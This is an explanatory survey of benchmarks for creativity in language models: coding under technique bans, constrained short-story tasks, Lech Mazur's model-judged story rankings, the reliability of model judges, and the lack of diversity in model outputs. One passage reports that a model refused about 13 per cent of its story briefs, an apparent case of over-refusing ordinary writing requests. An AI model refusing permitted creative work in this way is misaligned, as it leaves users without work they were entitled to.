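For this problem, the procedure banned for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples, in that order. The ban on sorting rules out the obvious method, but the first ban, on for loops, may change little because a programmer can mechanically rewrite a for loop as a while loop.

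The researchers applied this to 199 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and collected 30 correct human solutions to each. Every tested model received the same bans. These target GPT-4's habits, so another model may be banned from using a technique it would never have used.

The score, NeoGauge, is the average of this product over all problems:

correct (1 or 0) × obeys the bans (1 or 0) × share of techniques that no human solution used

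Suppose a solution uses recursion, sorting and a tuple, and only recursion is missing from the 30 human solutions. The solution scores 1/3 if it passes every test and obeys the bans, and 0 otherwise. The table gives GPT-4's results in per cent.

| Number of bans | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.1 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Obeys bans | 100.0 | 75.4 | 46.0 | 33.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
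| Both | 16.2 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New techniques | 4.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| NeoGauge | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The bans pushed GPT-4 towards techniques that people had not used, but mostly in programs that didn't work. The rise in NeoGauge from 1.0 to 1.4 is too small to mean much, since over 199 problems it amounts to less than one full point. With four or more bans, GPT-4 solved none of the problems, some of which may have had no solution. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

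Lu and colleagues conclude that the models barely show human-like creativity, but the comparison is unfair to the models. The researchers collected only correct human solutions, and nobody wrote them under the bans. The human score is the share of these existing solutions that happen to avoid the banned techniques, so it doesn't measure how well people would do if they had to look for another method.

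### Keeping a banned technique out

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, dealt with the problem of impossible tasks. In the part of their benchmark that uses prohibitions, which has 551 problems, one model adds bans and another has to solve the problem under them. They add the next ban only after the second model has found a solution that passes the tests and obeys all the bans so far. (The larger part of the benchmark, with 1,308 problems, asks for programs that combine two fields.)

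They multiply correctness by novelty, which here means distance from an ordinary solution written without the bans:

novelty = (1 − cosine similarity of the two programs) + (1 − share of four-character sequences they have in common)

If the cosine similarity is 0.9 and the programs share 60 per cent of their sequences, novelty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Some of this novelty comes from whoever set the task, as with rare words in a story prompt, because a program that is forbidden to use the ordinary method must differ from it.

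A program can test whether the code works, but a banned technique may be renamed or wrapped in other code, so the researchers use a model judge instructed to look for such cases. Compared with human labels, the judge had 94 per cent precision and 91 per cent recall. If these figures refer to "compliant" verdicts, about 6 per cent of the solutions it accepts break a ban, and it rejects 9 per cent of compliant solutions.

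The benchmark's own examples show how hard it is to decide whether a solution breaks a ban. One problem asks for a table that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, but bans loops and the usual formula "or any direct equivalent". The usual formula multiplies by 5/9. A Qwen model replaced the loop with a function that calls itself and replaced 5/9 with 1/3 + 2/9. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues praise both changes. But 1/3 + 2/9 equals 5/9, and the judge's instructions give "recursion that mimics a loop" as an example of breaking a ban on loops.

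In another example, the task is to calculate how many hamburgers someone can make from the ingredients in stock and a budget for buying more. The solution may not use binary search, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it must lie in. The solution that the researchers present as creative starts from an estimate and searches downwards in ever smaller steps. They call the estimate a safe upper bound, but it is a lower bound because it ignores leftover ingredients.

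Suppose a hamburger needs one piece of bread and one sausage, which cost 1 each, and the cook has three pieces of bread, one sausage and a budget of 2. The program counts one hamburger from stock and one made entirely from bought ingredients, which fits the budget, and returns 2. The right answer is 3, because the cook can spend the whole budget on sausages. The program's estimate is always affordable, so the new search method never runs. Banning a technique can produce a program that is different but wrong, so the tests have to be thorough enough to catch the error.

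Results on the whole benchmark suggest that working under bans and combining two fields require different skills. Letting a model reason before answering helped with the bans but hardly at all with the combinations. Larger Qwen2.5 models solved more problems than smaller ones, but their solutions were generally no more novel and sometimes less so. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, solved fewer than 60 per cent of the problems in each part.

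Forbidding a technique tests whether a writer or programmer knows another method and can make it work. Doing so is closer to invention than avoiding a letter is, but a model may have learned the other method from its training data too.

### Three words in five sentences

Required words are easier to satisfy. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) gave 60 people and 60 models three words at a time and asked for a creative story of at most five sentences. The words were either closely related ("stamp", "letter", "send") or far apart ("gloom", "payment", "exist"). They also ruled out the obvious plot, which for the first set was stamping a letter and sending it. Almost anyone can fit three words into five sentences, so most of the difficulty comes from this prohibition and the request to be creative.

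After removing stories that were too short or too long, the researchers had 431. Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience served as experts and rated all of them without knowing who had written which. Three language models also rated every story, and 96 lay readers rated 273 of them. These are the average ratings for creativity, out of 5:

| Judges | People's stories | Models' stories |
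|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts preferred the stories written by people by more than a point, and the lay readers preferred the models' stories by about as much. The language models also preferred the models' stories, more strongly than the lay readers did.

To find out why, Ismayilzada and colleagues tested which measurable features of a story predicted its rating. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more from the others written for the same words. Lay readers and model judges rated those stories lower and preferred stories with more distinct words. The models' stories were longer and had more complex sentences, so the lay readers may have mistaken elaborate language for creativity.

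But how much a story differs from the others may partly reflect whether a person or a model wrote it. The models' stories were so alike that the phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the people's stories. Experts also guessed correctly 94 per cent of the time whether a person or a model had written a story, so they may have been rewarding originality, marking down stories they recognised as machine-made, or both. Comparing ratings within the human stories alone would help to separate these explanations.

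Words that were far apart in meaning made the people's stories more varied, but had no significant effect on the variety of the models' stories. Requiring three such words was apparently not enough to move the models away from their usual kinds of stories, though these models were from 2024 or earlier.

The study also scored stories automatically, and later researchers have adopted its measures. Hou and colleagues used its novelty and surprise scores in their set of creativity tasks, and Glazer and colleagues used surprise as their main sign of creativity on these stories. Both scores start from the spread of a text, D, which is the average distance in meaning between its main words:

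novelty = 2 × |D of the story − D of all the stories together|

surprise = 2 × the average of |D of a sentence − D of the sentence before|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, so a story whose words are unusually close together in meaning can score as high for novelty as one whose words are unusually far apart. The surprise formula compares the spreads of consecutive sentences. If three sentences have spreads of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.60, the differences are 0.02 and 0.12, and surprise is 0.14. If a story jumps from a post office to the moon but both sentences have the same spread, surprise is zero. The researchers describe surprise as the distance in meaning between consecutive sentences, which would be a more sensible measure, but the printed formula doesn't calculate that.

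### Filling linked gaps in a mystery

Requiring only three words leaves a story's plot open. *QUIET* (Zou and Xu, 2026) instead supplies most of an unpublished Chinese mystery story and leaves 36 gaps for the model to fill. The narrator begins by saying that something is wrong with their brain, and the model has to invent the symptom, a job that depends on that symptom, and an object the narrator must always carry. Later passages explain how the narrator loses the object and whether they can replace it, so an early choice can make later gaps hard to fill.

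The gaps form seven groups, with 20 requirements in all. Three model judges rate how well the answers meet each requirement, and each group then receives this score:

score = satisfaction × (1 + surprise)

Satisfaction and surprise both run from 0 to 1, so the maximum score is 2 for a group and 14 for the story. Surprise is the distance in meaning between a model's answers and the average answer of all 12 tested models. For the first group, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a satisfaction of 0.92 and a surprise of 0.47, so it scored 0.92 × (1 + 0.47), or about 1.35.

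Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 8.69 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo came last with 6.44, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had the second-highest surprise score. Zou and Xu suggest that an old model gives different answers from the newer ones, and that their measure wrongly counts this difference as creativity. Adding another model to the test can therefore change the surprise scores of the others.

The three judges agreed only weakly on the satisfaction score, although the researchers describe it as an objective matter of logic, more like marking an exam than reviewing a novel. Agreement was 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale from six points to three barely changed it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini were both judges and contestants. The researchers have not yet included their separate score for consistency across the links between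 gaps, which are the most distinctive part of the design.

Before testing models, they had given the same story to 135 writing enthusiasts. One hundred gave up partway, many complaining that their earlier choices had blocked later ones. Another 31 finished with conventional answers, such as amnesia for the symptom and detective for the job. Only four gave answers that the organisers found both fitting and surprising. All 12 models filled every gap, which Zou and Xu take as a sign that models cannot tell when their earlier choices have left them without a good answer. But the models were told to fill every gap, while the volunteers could stop whenever they liked. Nobody scored the volunteers' answers in the same way as the models', so the study also cannot show which group did better.

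Linked gaps test whether a writer can keep a plot consistent while adding to it, which is much closer to writing a story than avoiding a letter is. But the study used only one story, with much of the plot already supplied.

### Easy checks and separate ratings

Constraints that are easier for a program to check are usually weaker tests of invention, because a program needs an exact rule and an exact rule often has a routine solution. For example, a writer can delete every e, mention three required words in passing or rewrite a loop as recursion. Inventing a painful symptom that makes someone uniquely suited to a job takes more imagination, but judges disagree about whether an answer meets that requirement.

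Passing an automatic check can require creativity if there is no routine way to pass. For example, a program can check a mathematical proof that took great ingenuity to find, and a simple test can confirm that a new algorithm works. But there is almost always a routine way to write a story that passes, because a rule that a program can check covers so little of what makes a story good.

Defenders of constrained writing can reply that a checkable rule doesn't have to measure creativity by itself, because a program can check the rule while judges rate the story separately. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trains models to write stories using three required words, comes close to this separation. Its judge rates originality, imagination and engagement, but must cap the score if the story ignores a required word. The judge also considers whether the words fit "naturally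 and inventively". A benchmark that requires ten elements in each story can work similarly.

This is a good reply, because the rule makes a prepared story harder to use and gives every writer the same task, while raters judge the qualities the rule doesn't test. But if nearly every model can follow the rule, the ranking depends almost entirely on the ratings. In the five-sentence study, using lay readers instead of experts reversed the result.

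## Scoring constrained stories with model judges

Lech Mazur, who maintains a collection of public tests for language models, runs one of the best-known benchmarks of constrained story writing. Each model writes hundreds of short stories, each with ten required elements, and other language models judge them. In April 2026, Mazur had the judges start comparing stories in pairs instead of grading each one separately. This removed several sources of error, but the ranking still depends on which kinds of stories language models tend to choose.

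### Ten elements in one story

Each brief contains one element from each of ten categories. Here is an invented example:

| Category | Required element |
|---|---|
| Character | a retired lock-keeper |
| Object | a cracked hand bell |
| Concept | the price of silence |
| Attribute | stubbornly punctual |
| Action | forge |
| Method | through notes pinned to a tree |
| Setting | a flooded railway station |
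| Timeframe | between two tides |
| Motivation | to return a borrowed name |
| Tone | dry tenderness |

A weak story would leave the bell on a shelf and have someone remark on the lock-keeper's punctuality. A better one would make the elements depend on each other. The lock-keeper might have forged his work papers in a dead colleague's name and now want to give the name back to the man's daughter, who is stranded at the station until the tide goes out. A judge can check for the bell in seconds, but whether the tone conveys dry tenderness is a matter of opinion.

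Because the elements are random, they provide less of a plot than the constraints GPT-4 derived from human stories for CS4. Models also have more room to develop them, since a 450-word story has 45 words per element, compared with about 13 per constraint in CS4's longest prompts.

### Grades from 0 to 10

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, describes the original scoring method on its page *Lech Mazur Writing*. Each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Seven language models graded every story on 16 questions, which makes 56,000 grades per model. A model's score was its average grade on a scale from 0 to 10.

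Six of the questions were about the writing: character development, plot structure, atmosphere, storytelling craft, originality and cohesion. The other ten asked how well the story integrated each required element. If all 16 counted equally, the elements made up 62.5 per cent of the score. Suppose a dull story averages 6 on the six writing questions and 9.5 on the ten elements, while a livelier one averages 9 and 7.5. The dull story wins:

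dull story: (6 × 6 + 10 × 9.5) ÷ 16 = 8.19

lively story: (6 × 9 + 10 × 7.5) ÷ 16 = 8.06

Originality was only one question, so raising its score from 5 to 9 would add just 0.25 to the total. Integrating an element well does take more than following instructions, since a judge should give the bell a high grade only if the plot needs it. But the total still mixed this skill with the overall quality of the story, so two models could reach the same total in very different ways.

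Absolute grading also fails when a judge is too generous. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B grade 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale from 1 to 5. Every story got a 5 for creativity, originality, fluency, elaboration, effectiveness and value. Identical scores cannot rank the five models, and having the same judge grade more stories this way would not help. Mazur's panel had more judges and a longer scale, which probably separated the models better, but strong models will still score close together near the top of any fixed scale if judges find little to criticise.

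### Two stories from the same brief

Under the new method, a judge compares two stories that different models wrote to the same brief and states which is better and by how much. The software records the answer as a signed margin. For example, +2 could mean the first story is clearly better, and −1 that the second is slightly better.

Matching the briefs removes some unfairness. If a judge scores every story one point too high, the margin between the two stories stays the same. A brief whose elements barely fit together is equally hard for both writers. Matching also helps in assigning credit for novelty, because both stories include the lock-keeper and the flooded station, so neither gains an advantage from them.

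When a model compares two stories, its verdict can depend on which comes first. Mazur's software estimates this bias and subtracts it from the margins. If a judge gives the first story an average advantage of 0.5, a margin of +2 becomes +1.5 and a margin of −1 becomes −1.5.

Lech Mazur (2026) measured position bias in a separate test, announced on 21 April. Judges compared two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compared them again in the opposite order. In cases with a decisive verdict, the median judge reversed its choice 45 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 was the least consistent, at 66 per cent. A judge choosing at random would reverse its choice 50 per cent of the time, so GPT-5.4's higher rate indicates a preference for one position.

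These figures probably exaggerate the problem for the story benchmark, because two versions of the same story are almost equally good, and judges should be more consistent when the stories differ in quality. Still, subtracting an average cannot add information that the judge never provided. If a judge always preferred the first story by the same margin, the correction would reduce every margin to zero, which would be fair to both models but would not show which one wrote better stories.

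### Thurstone ratings

To combine thousands of comparisons into one ranking, Mazur uses a method based on a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each language model has a rating, which represents the average quality of its stories as judges perceive it. A particular story may seem better or worse than that average, and Thurstone's model assumes that these variations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest version, the variations are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 for every language model. The probability that a story by A beats a story by B is then

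P(A beats B) = Φ((A's rating − B's rating) ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2.

Suppose A has a rating of 1.0 and B has 0.3. The gap is 0.7, and 0.7 ÷ √2 is about 0.49, so A should win about 69 per cent of the time. In practice the software works backwards from the results to find the ratings that fit them best. If A wins 69 of 100 comparisons with B, the gap should be about 0.7. If B also wins 69 of 100 against a third model, C, then C's rating should be about −0.4. The gap between A and C is then 1.4, so A should beat C about 84 per cent of the time, even if no judge has compared them.

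Elo ratings work similarly but use a slightly different curve. Mazur's calculation uses the margin of each win as well as the winner, so the simple formula does not convert the published ratings exactly into win rates.

The prediction about A and C assumes that the judges' preferences are consistent, and sometimes they are not. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* examines AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers to general instructions. The paper reports cases in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. No single scale can represent these preferences. The risk matters for Mazur's benchmark because judges had compared only 134 of the 253 possible pairs of models by the April 2026 ranking. The order within each of the other 119 pairs depends entirely on how the two models did against others.

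### The ranking of April 2026

The April ranking covered 23 models, whose ratings average zero. The table shows the top seven and two others. The last column gives each model's estimated chance of beating the rest of the pool.

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 4.04 | 3.79 to 4.35 | 91.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 3.63 | 3.37 to 3.91 | 88.8% |
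| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.34 | 3.17 to 3.47 | 86.5% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.15 | 2.69 to 3.61 | 84.9% |
| 5 | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 3.04 | 2.54 to 3.49 | 83.9% |
| 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.54 | 2.33 to 2.77 | 79.2% |
| 7 | Mistral Medium | 1.66 | 1.48 to 1.86 | 69.9% |
| 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.71 | −0.92 to −0.47 | 40.3% |
| 23 | Grok 4.20 beta | −5.72 | −5.93 to −5.51 | 1.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top six places, clearly ahead of the seventh, but the order among the six is less certain. The intervals for second to fifth place overlap, and so do those for the two versions of GPT-5.4. Mazur also publishes ratings from the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to Elo, for reference. In those ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 is second instead of third and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is ahead of GPT-5.2.

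The two methods' results differ much more further down the ranking. Ernie 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast are 17th and 18th in the main ranking but share last place under Bradley–Terry, both with a rating of −14.98. Identical extreme ratings usually mean that the models won none of their comparisons, in which case Bradley–Terry has no finite estimate for them. Both have unusually wide intervals in the main ranking, so they had probably taken part in few comparisons.

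Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of its 400 briefs, or about 13 per cent. The benchmark ignored these refusals and compared only the 347 stories the model wrote. This is reasonable for measuring how well it writes when it doesn't refuse, but someone who wanted a story would count a refusal as a failure. If each refusal counted as a loss, the model's chance of winning would fall from 86.5 to about 75 per cent, and it would drop from third place to sixth. The refusals could also distort the rating of the stories it wrote, if it tended to refuse briefs that it would have handled unusually well or badly.

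*AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter by Doroshenko (2026), published a later ranking of 25 models on 27 May 2026. GPT-5.5 was first and GPT-5.4 second, both with extra-high reasoning and a rounded rating of 3.2. GPT-5.4's rating had fallen by about 0.8 points since April, but this does not mean that its stories had become worse. The ratings average zero, so adding strong models lowers the other models' ratings. If the only change had been the addition of two versions of GPT-5.5, rated 3.2 and 3.0, the other ratings would have fallen by about 0.25. The rest of the fall must have come from new comparisons or a change in the spread of the ratings.

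### Epoch AI's frozen copy

Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the benchmark because these numbers shift. It combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, and each benchmark must have scores on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. A grade of 8 out of 10 is easy to convert to that scale, but a rating of 3.2 is not, because it depends on which other models are in the pool. Epoch AI kept the leaderboard of 8 August 2025, which has grades for 50 models, and now treats the benchmark as historical.

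Absolute grading continued until a fourth version, which Mazur archived in April 2026. Epoch AI incorrectly calls that earlier leaderboard the last version to use absolute grades.

Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" but gives no reason for the label. It explains the freeze by citing the new ratings, which would make the old grades outdated rather than flawed. The label might refer to the model judges or to how the rubric weighted the elements, but that is speculation.

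Under the old grading, an 8 from one panel of judges may not mean the same as an 8 from another, and a generous panel can hide a small difference between two models. But the old grades do allow a comparison of 50 models under one procedure. The newer ratings are better for comparing strong models but worse for measuring progress over time. To measure progress, Mazur would have to keep some old stories in the pool and fix their ratings permanently, so that every new model's stories were compared with the same ones.

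### How often judges agree with readers

Both scoring methods assume that language models can recognise a good story. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this against reader votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt. Each of the 2,480 test pairs contains two human-written stories for the same prompt, and the judge must pick the one with more upvotes.

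Raw vote counts would be misleading, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs:

1. They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, and pairs whose vote counts were less than 25 per cent apart.
2. They kept a pair only if the story with more votes was also the newer one. An older story has had longer to collect votes, so its lead may reflect time rather than quality.
3. They balanced the pairs by length. Before this step, the more popular story was the longer one in 65 per cent of pairs, and a judge could have done fairly well by always choosing it.

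The test stories date from 2023 or later, to make it less likely that the judges had seen them in training. Fein and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of position bias. A judge guessing at random would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
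| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% |
| Llama 8B, trained on LitBench | 78% |

The last judge learned from 43,827 other pairs of stories from before 2023. Training let a small model beat far larger ones, so the votes clearly follow a pattern, which partly reflects the taste of one forum. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke. They also concede that social dynamics, the time of posting and an author's reputation can influence votes. It is hard to say how far 73 per cent falls short of what is possible unless we know how often two human readers would agree about these pairs.

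A trained judge that wrote out its reasons before choosing a winner agreed with the votes 72 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for one that simply named the winner. Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning, which helps with mathematics and code, adds noise to judgements of story quality. A detailed and sensible explanation from a judge is therefore weak evidence that its choice is right.

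Mazur's benchmark compares pairs of stories written by models, and a judge that agrees with people about human stories may not agree with them about these. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the trained Llama judge to pick the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 people compared the two stories without help from the judge. They preferred the judge's favourite 56.4 per cent of the time. That is a small advantage for the best of 64 stories over the worst, though this may be partly because the stories were much alike.

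The trained judge also did poorly on several existing sets of writing comparisons, many of which involve machine-written or edited text. It was right 54 per cent of the time on pairs from LM Arena and 47 per cent on 144 pairs from the *New Yorker* study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. Training on Reddit votes evidently did not enable it to identify good prose in general. Untrained judges might do better on these sets because they have not been trained on the forum's preferences.

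*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, in which a judge picks the preferred story out of four written for the same premise. GPT-4o was the best of the existing judges, picking correctly 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Judges generally did better when the preferred story stood out for its fluency than when it stood out for creativity or characterization. Judges trained specifically to score answers tended to prefer stories by models to stories by people.

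The answer key for this test comes partly from language models. Four models first ranked the stories for each premise. If their rankings largely agreed, people only checked the majority verdict. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. Someone checking an existing answer may accept one they would not have chosen, so a preference shared by all four models could have entered the answer key, and a model judge with the same preference would then get credit for it.

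All the untrained judges in the LitBench table date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better judges, but writing well doesn't guarantee it. GPT-5.4 came first in Mazur's ranking of writers but was the least consistent judge in the test of position bias.

### A taste for machine-written stories

Tutone and colleagues compared a model judge with human readers directly. Their 200 stories comprised 100 from r/WritingPrompts and the 100 by recent models that had received so many perfect grades. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the stories on 11 qualities from 1 to 5, and Llama 3.3 70B did the same. Neither the readers nor the judge knew who had written which story. These are the average ratings for five of the qualities:

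| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The readers saw little difference between the two groups of stories. They rated the models' stories significantly higher on only two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and the other nine differences could easily be due to chance. The judge rated the models' stories significantly higher on all 11.

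The judge's ratings of the human-written stories also agreed poorly with readers' ratings, with a Kendall's tau of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The two sets of creativity ratings seemed to reflect different qualities. Readers' ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and had no significant relationship with surprise.

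Automatic formulas did no better. The Creativity Index measures only how little of a text's wording overlaps with text on the web. Its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07, so it cannot replace their ratings.

The study's design probably made agreement look worse than it was. Each story had only 2.2 readers on average, and different people read different stories, so a low rating could mean a weak story or a strict reader. If two readers' ratings typically correlated at 0.3 (an invented figure), even a judge that perfectly matched the average opinion of a very large audience would correlate at only about 0.7 with the average of 2.2 readers.

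Translation may also have hidden differences between the human and machine stories. About 91 per cent of the participants were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading a model's prose. The two groups of stories also had different prompts, so some of the judge's preference could come from the premises, a problem that matched briefs prevent.

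Tutone and colleagues describe the judge's preference as self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model. The judge seems to have favoured a style that models from several companies share. In a panel like Mazur's, choosing judges from different companies would help if each judge favoured its own stories, because the biases would partly cancel out, but it would do little about a preference they all share.

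A standard formula shows why adding judges does not solve this. Suppose each judge's rating has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The typical error of the average of n judges is

error of the average = σ × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If the errors are independent, r is zero, and seven judges reduce the error to 0.38σ. If r is 0.5, seven judges reduce it only to 0.76σ, and even 700 judges leave it at 0.71σ. The software calculates the intervals in Mazur's ranking by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing stories and judges. The intervals therefore show how much the ratings depend on the particular stories and judges, but they do not include the error that the judges share. If every judge on the panel gives higher scores to ornate sentences, every sample will have the same bias.

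The same reasoning applies to the 73 per cent in LitBench. Suppose readers prefer A's story to B's on all 25 briefs, and a judge has a 73 per cent chance of agreeing with them on each brief, independently of the others. There is a more than 99 per cent chance that most of its verdicts will favour A, so a judge that often makes mistakes can still rank A and B reliably. But if the mistakes happen because the judge is biased towards B's style, they will all favour B, and more comparisons will make the wrong answer look more certain.

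Matched briefs do not help here, because the two writers can have different styles even when they use the same ten elements. Developers could also use model judges to reward stories during training, which could raise a model's rating without making its stories any better for people.

Surge AI's ranking by professional writers gives some reason for concern about model judges. It had a Google model in the top three, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro came 15th in Mazur's model-judged ranking. The benchmarks used different prompts and may have tested different versions of Google's models, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a model that does well with one kind of judge may do much worse with another.

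People could check Mazur's ranking by reading a few hundred of the pairs that the model judges compared. If the readers disagreed with the judges about equally often whichever model the judges preferred, most of the errors would cancel out in the ranking. If they disagreed mainly when the judges preferred GPT-5.4, part of its lead would come from the judges' taste.

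## Variety across many stories from the same model

Suppose one model writes 100 different stories and another writes the same story 100 times with the names changed. A judge that scores each story separately could give all of them 8 out of 10, so the scores wouldn't show that the second model repeated itself. Mazur's paired comparisons don't detect the repetition either, because the two stories in a pair always come from different models.

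Researchers measure output diversity, which is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same request many times. Repetition doesn't matter to a parent who wants one bedtime story, but a parent who asks every night will soon notice it. It also weakens claims about a model's ability, because a good story written 100 times is evidence of only one good idea. Researchers have to measure diversity directly, since Schapiro and colleagues found that word-association scores do not predict it.

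### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. Each model answered five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The researchers then looked for the most common names, places and professions. They found that 88.3 per cent of the stories contained at least one of just 11 words: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. These are the five most common:

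| Word | Share of stories | Uses per million words, models | Uses per million words, published novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 3,005 | 5.5 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 1,495 | 7.2 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 2,428 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 5,200 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 1,221 | 0.0 |

In one of Gemini's stories, a character named Elias lives in an obsidian lighthouse that signals to the stars, and tends a captured nebula instead of a lamp. A judge who read only that story could reasonably call it original. But all four models often write about lighthouses. Their recurring names and titles differ. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's, while 56 per cent of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

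People rarely use these words. In a collection of 272,600 stories from r/WritingPrompts, the counts for the 11 words add up to 3,890 stories, so at most 1.4 per cent contain any of them. The comparison is unfair to the models because the people were answering many different prompts and the models were answering five versions of one. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar results from more complex prompts, but they concentrate on the simple ones.

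They looked for the source of the words in OLMo 3's public training data. The words were rare in the web text used for pretraining. In the post-training data, 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained at least one of them. The share was 3.0 per cent in the example answers, 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the data for reinforcement learning, the final stage.

Hamilton and Mimno think all current models have probably learned from similar preference data, which would explain why models from different companies share the habit. But even 10.9 per cent is far below the share in the generated stories, so the frequency of the words in the data cannot fully explain it. The researchers speculate that training steers models away from the many other stories that contain copyrighted characters or adult content, leaving the harmless lighthouse keeper. Training a model without the 3,053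 stories would test how much they matter.

### Average similarity between answers

Counting words requires knowing which words to count. A more general method represents each whole answer as a vector, called an embedding, much as the DAT does with single words. The average cosine similarity between all pairs of answers measures how alike they are.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, which gives 1,225 pairs of answers per model and request. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request. Different models also gave similar answers to the same request, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Answers to different requests usually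 had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2.

An average similarity score can hide whether a model is repeating ideas or phrasing. Suppose a model writes four metaphors about time, three comparing it to a river and one to a thief. If each pair of river metaphors has a similarity of 0.9, and each pairing of a river metaphor with the thief metaphor has 0.7, the average over all six pairs is (3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7) ÷ 6 = 0.8. Another model compares time to a river, a thief, a candle and a glacier, but phrases all four metaphors in the same way. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, its average is the same as the first model's, even though it had four ideas instead of two.

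Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that pairs of answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when the answers expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same format.

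Labelling the ideas themselves gives clearer evidence of repetition. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might well repeat it too. Nobody knows how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

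They also found that a different prompt can raise diversity on the embedding measures without clearly producing more ideas. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the embeddings much more varied. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Counting answers that differ in substance

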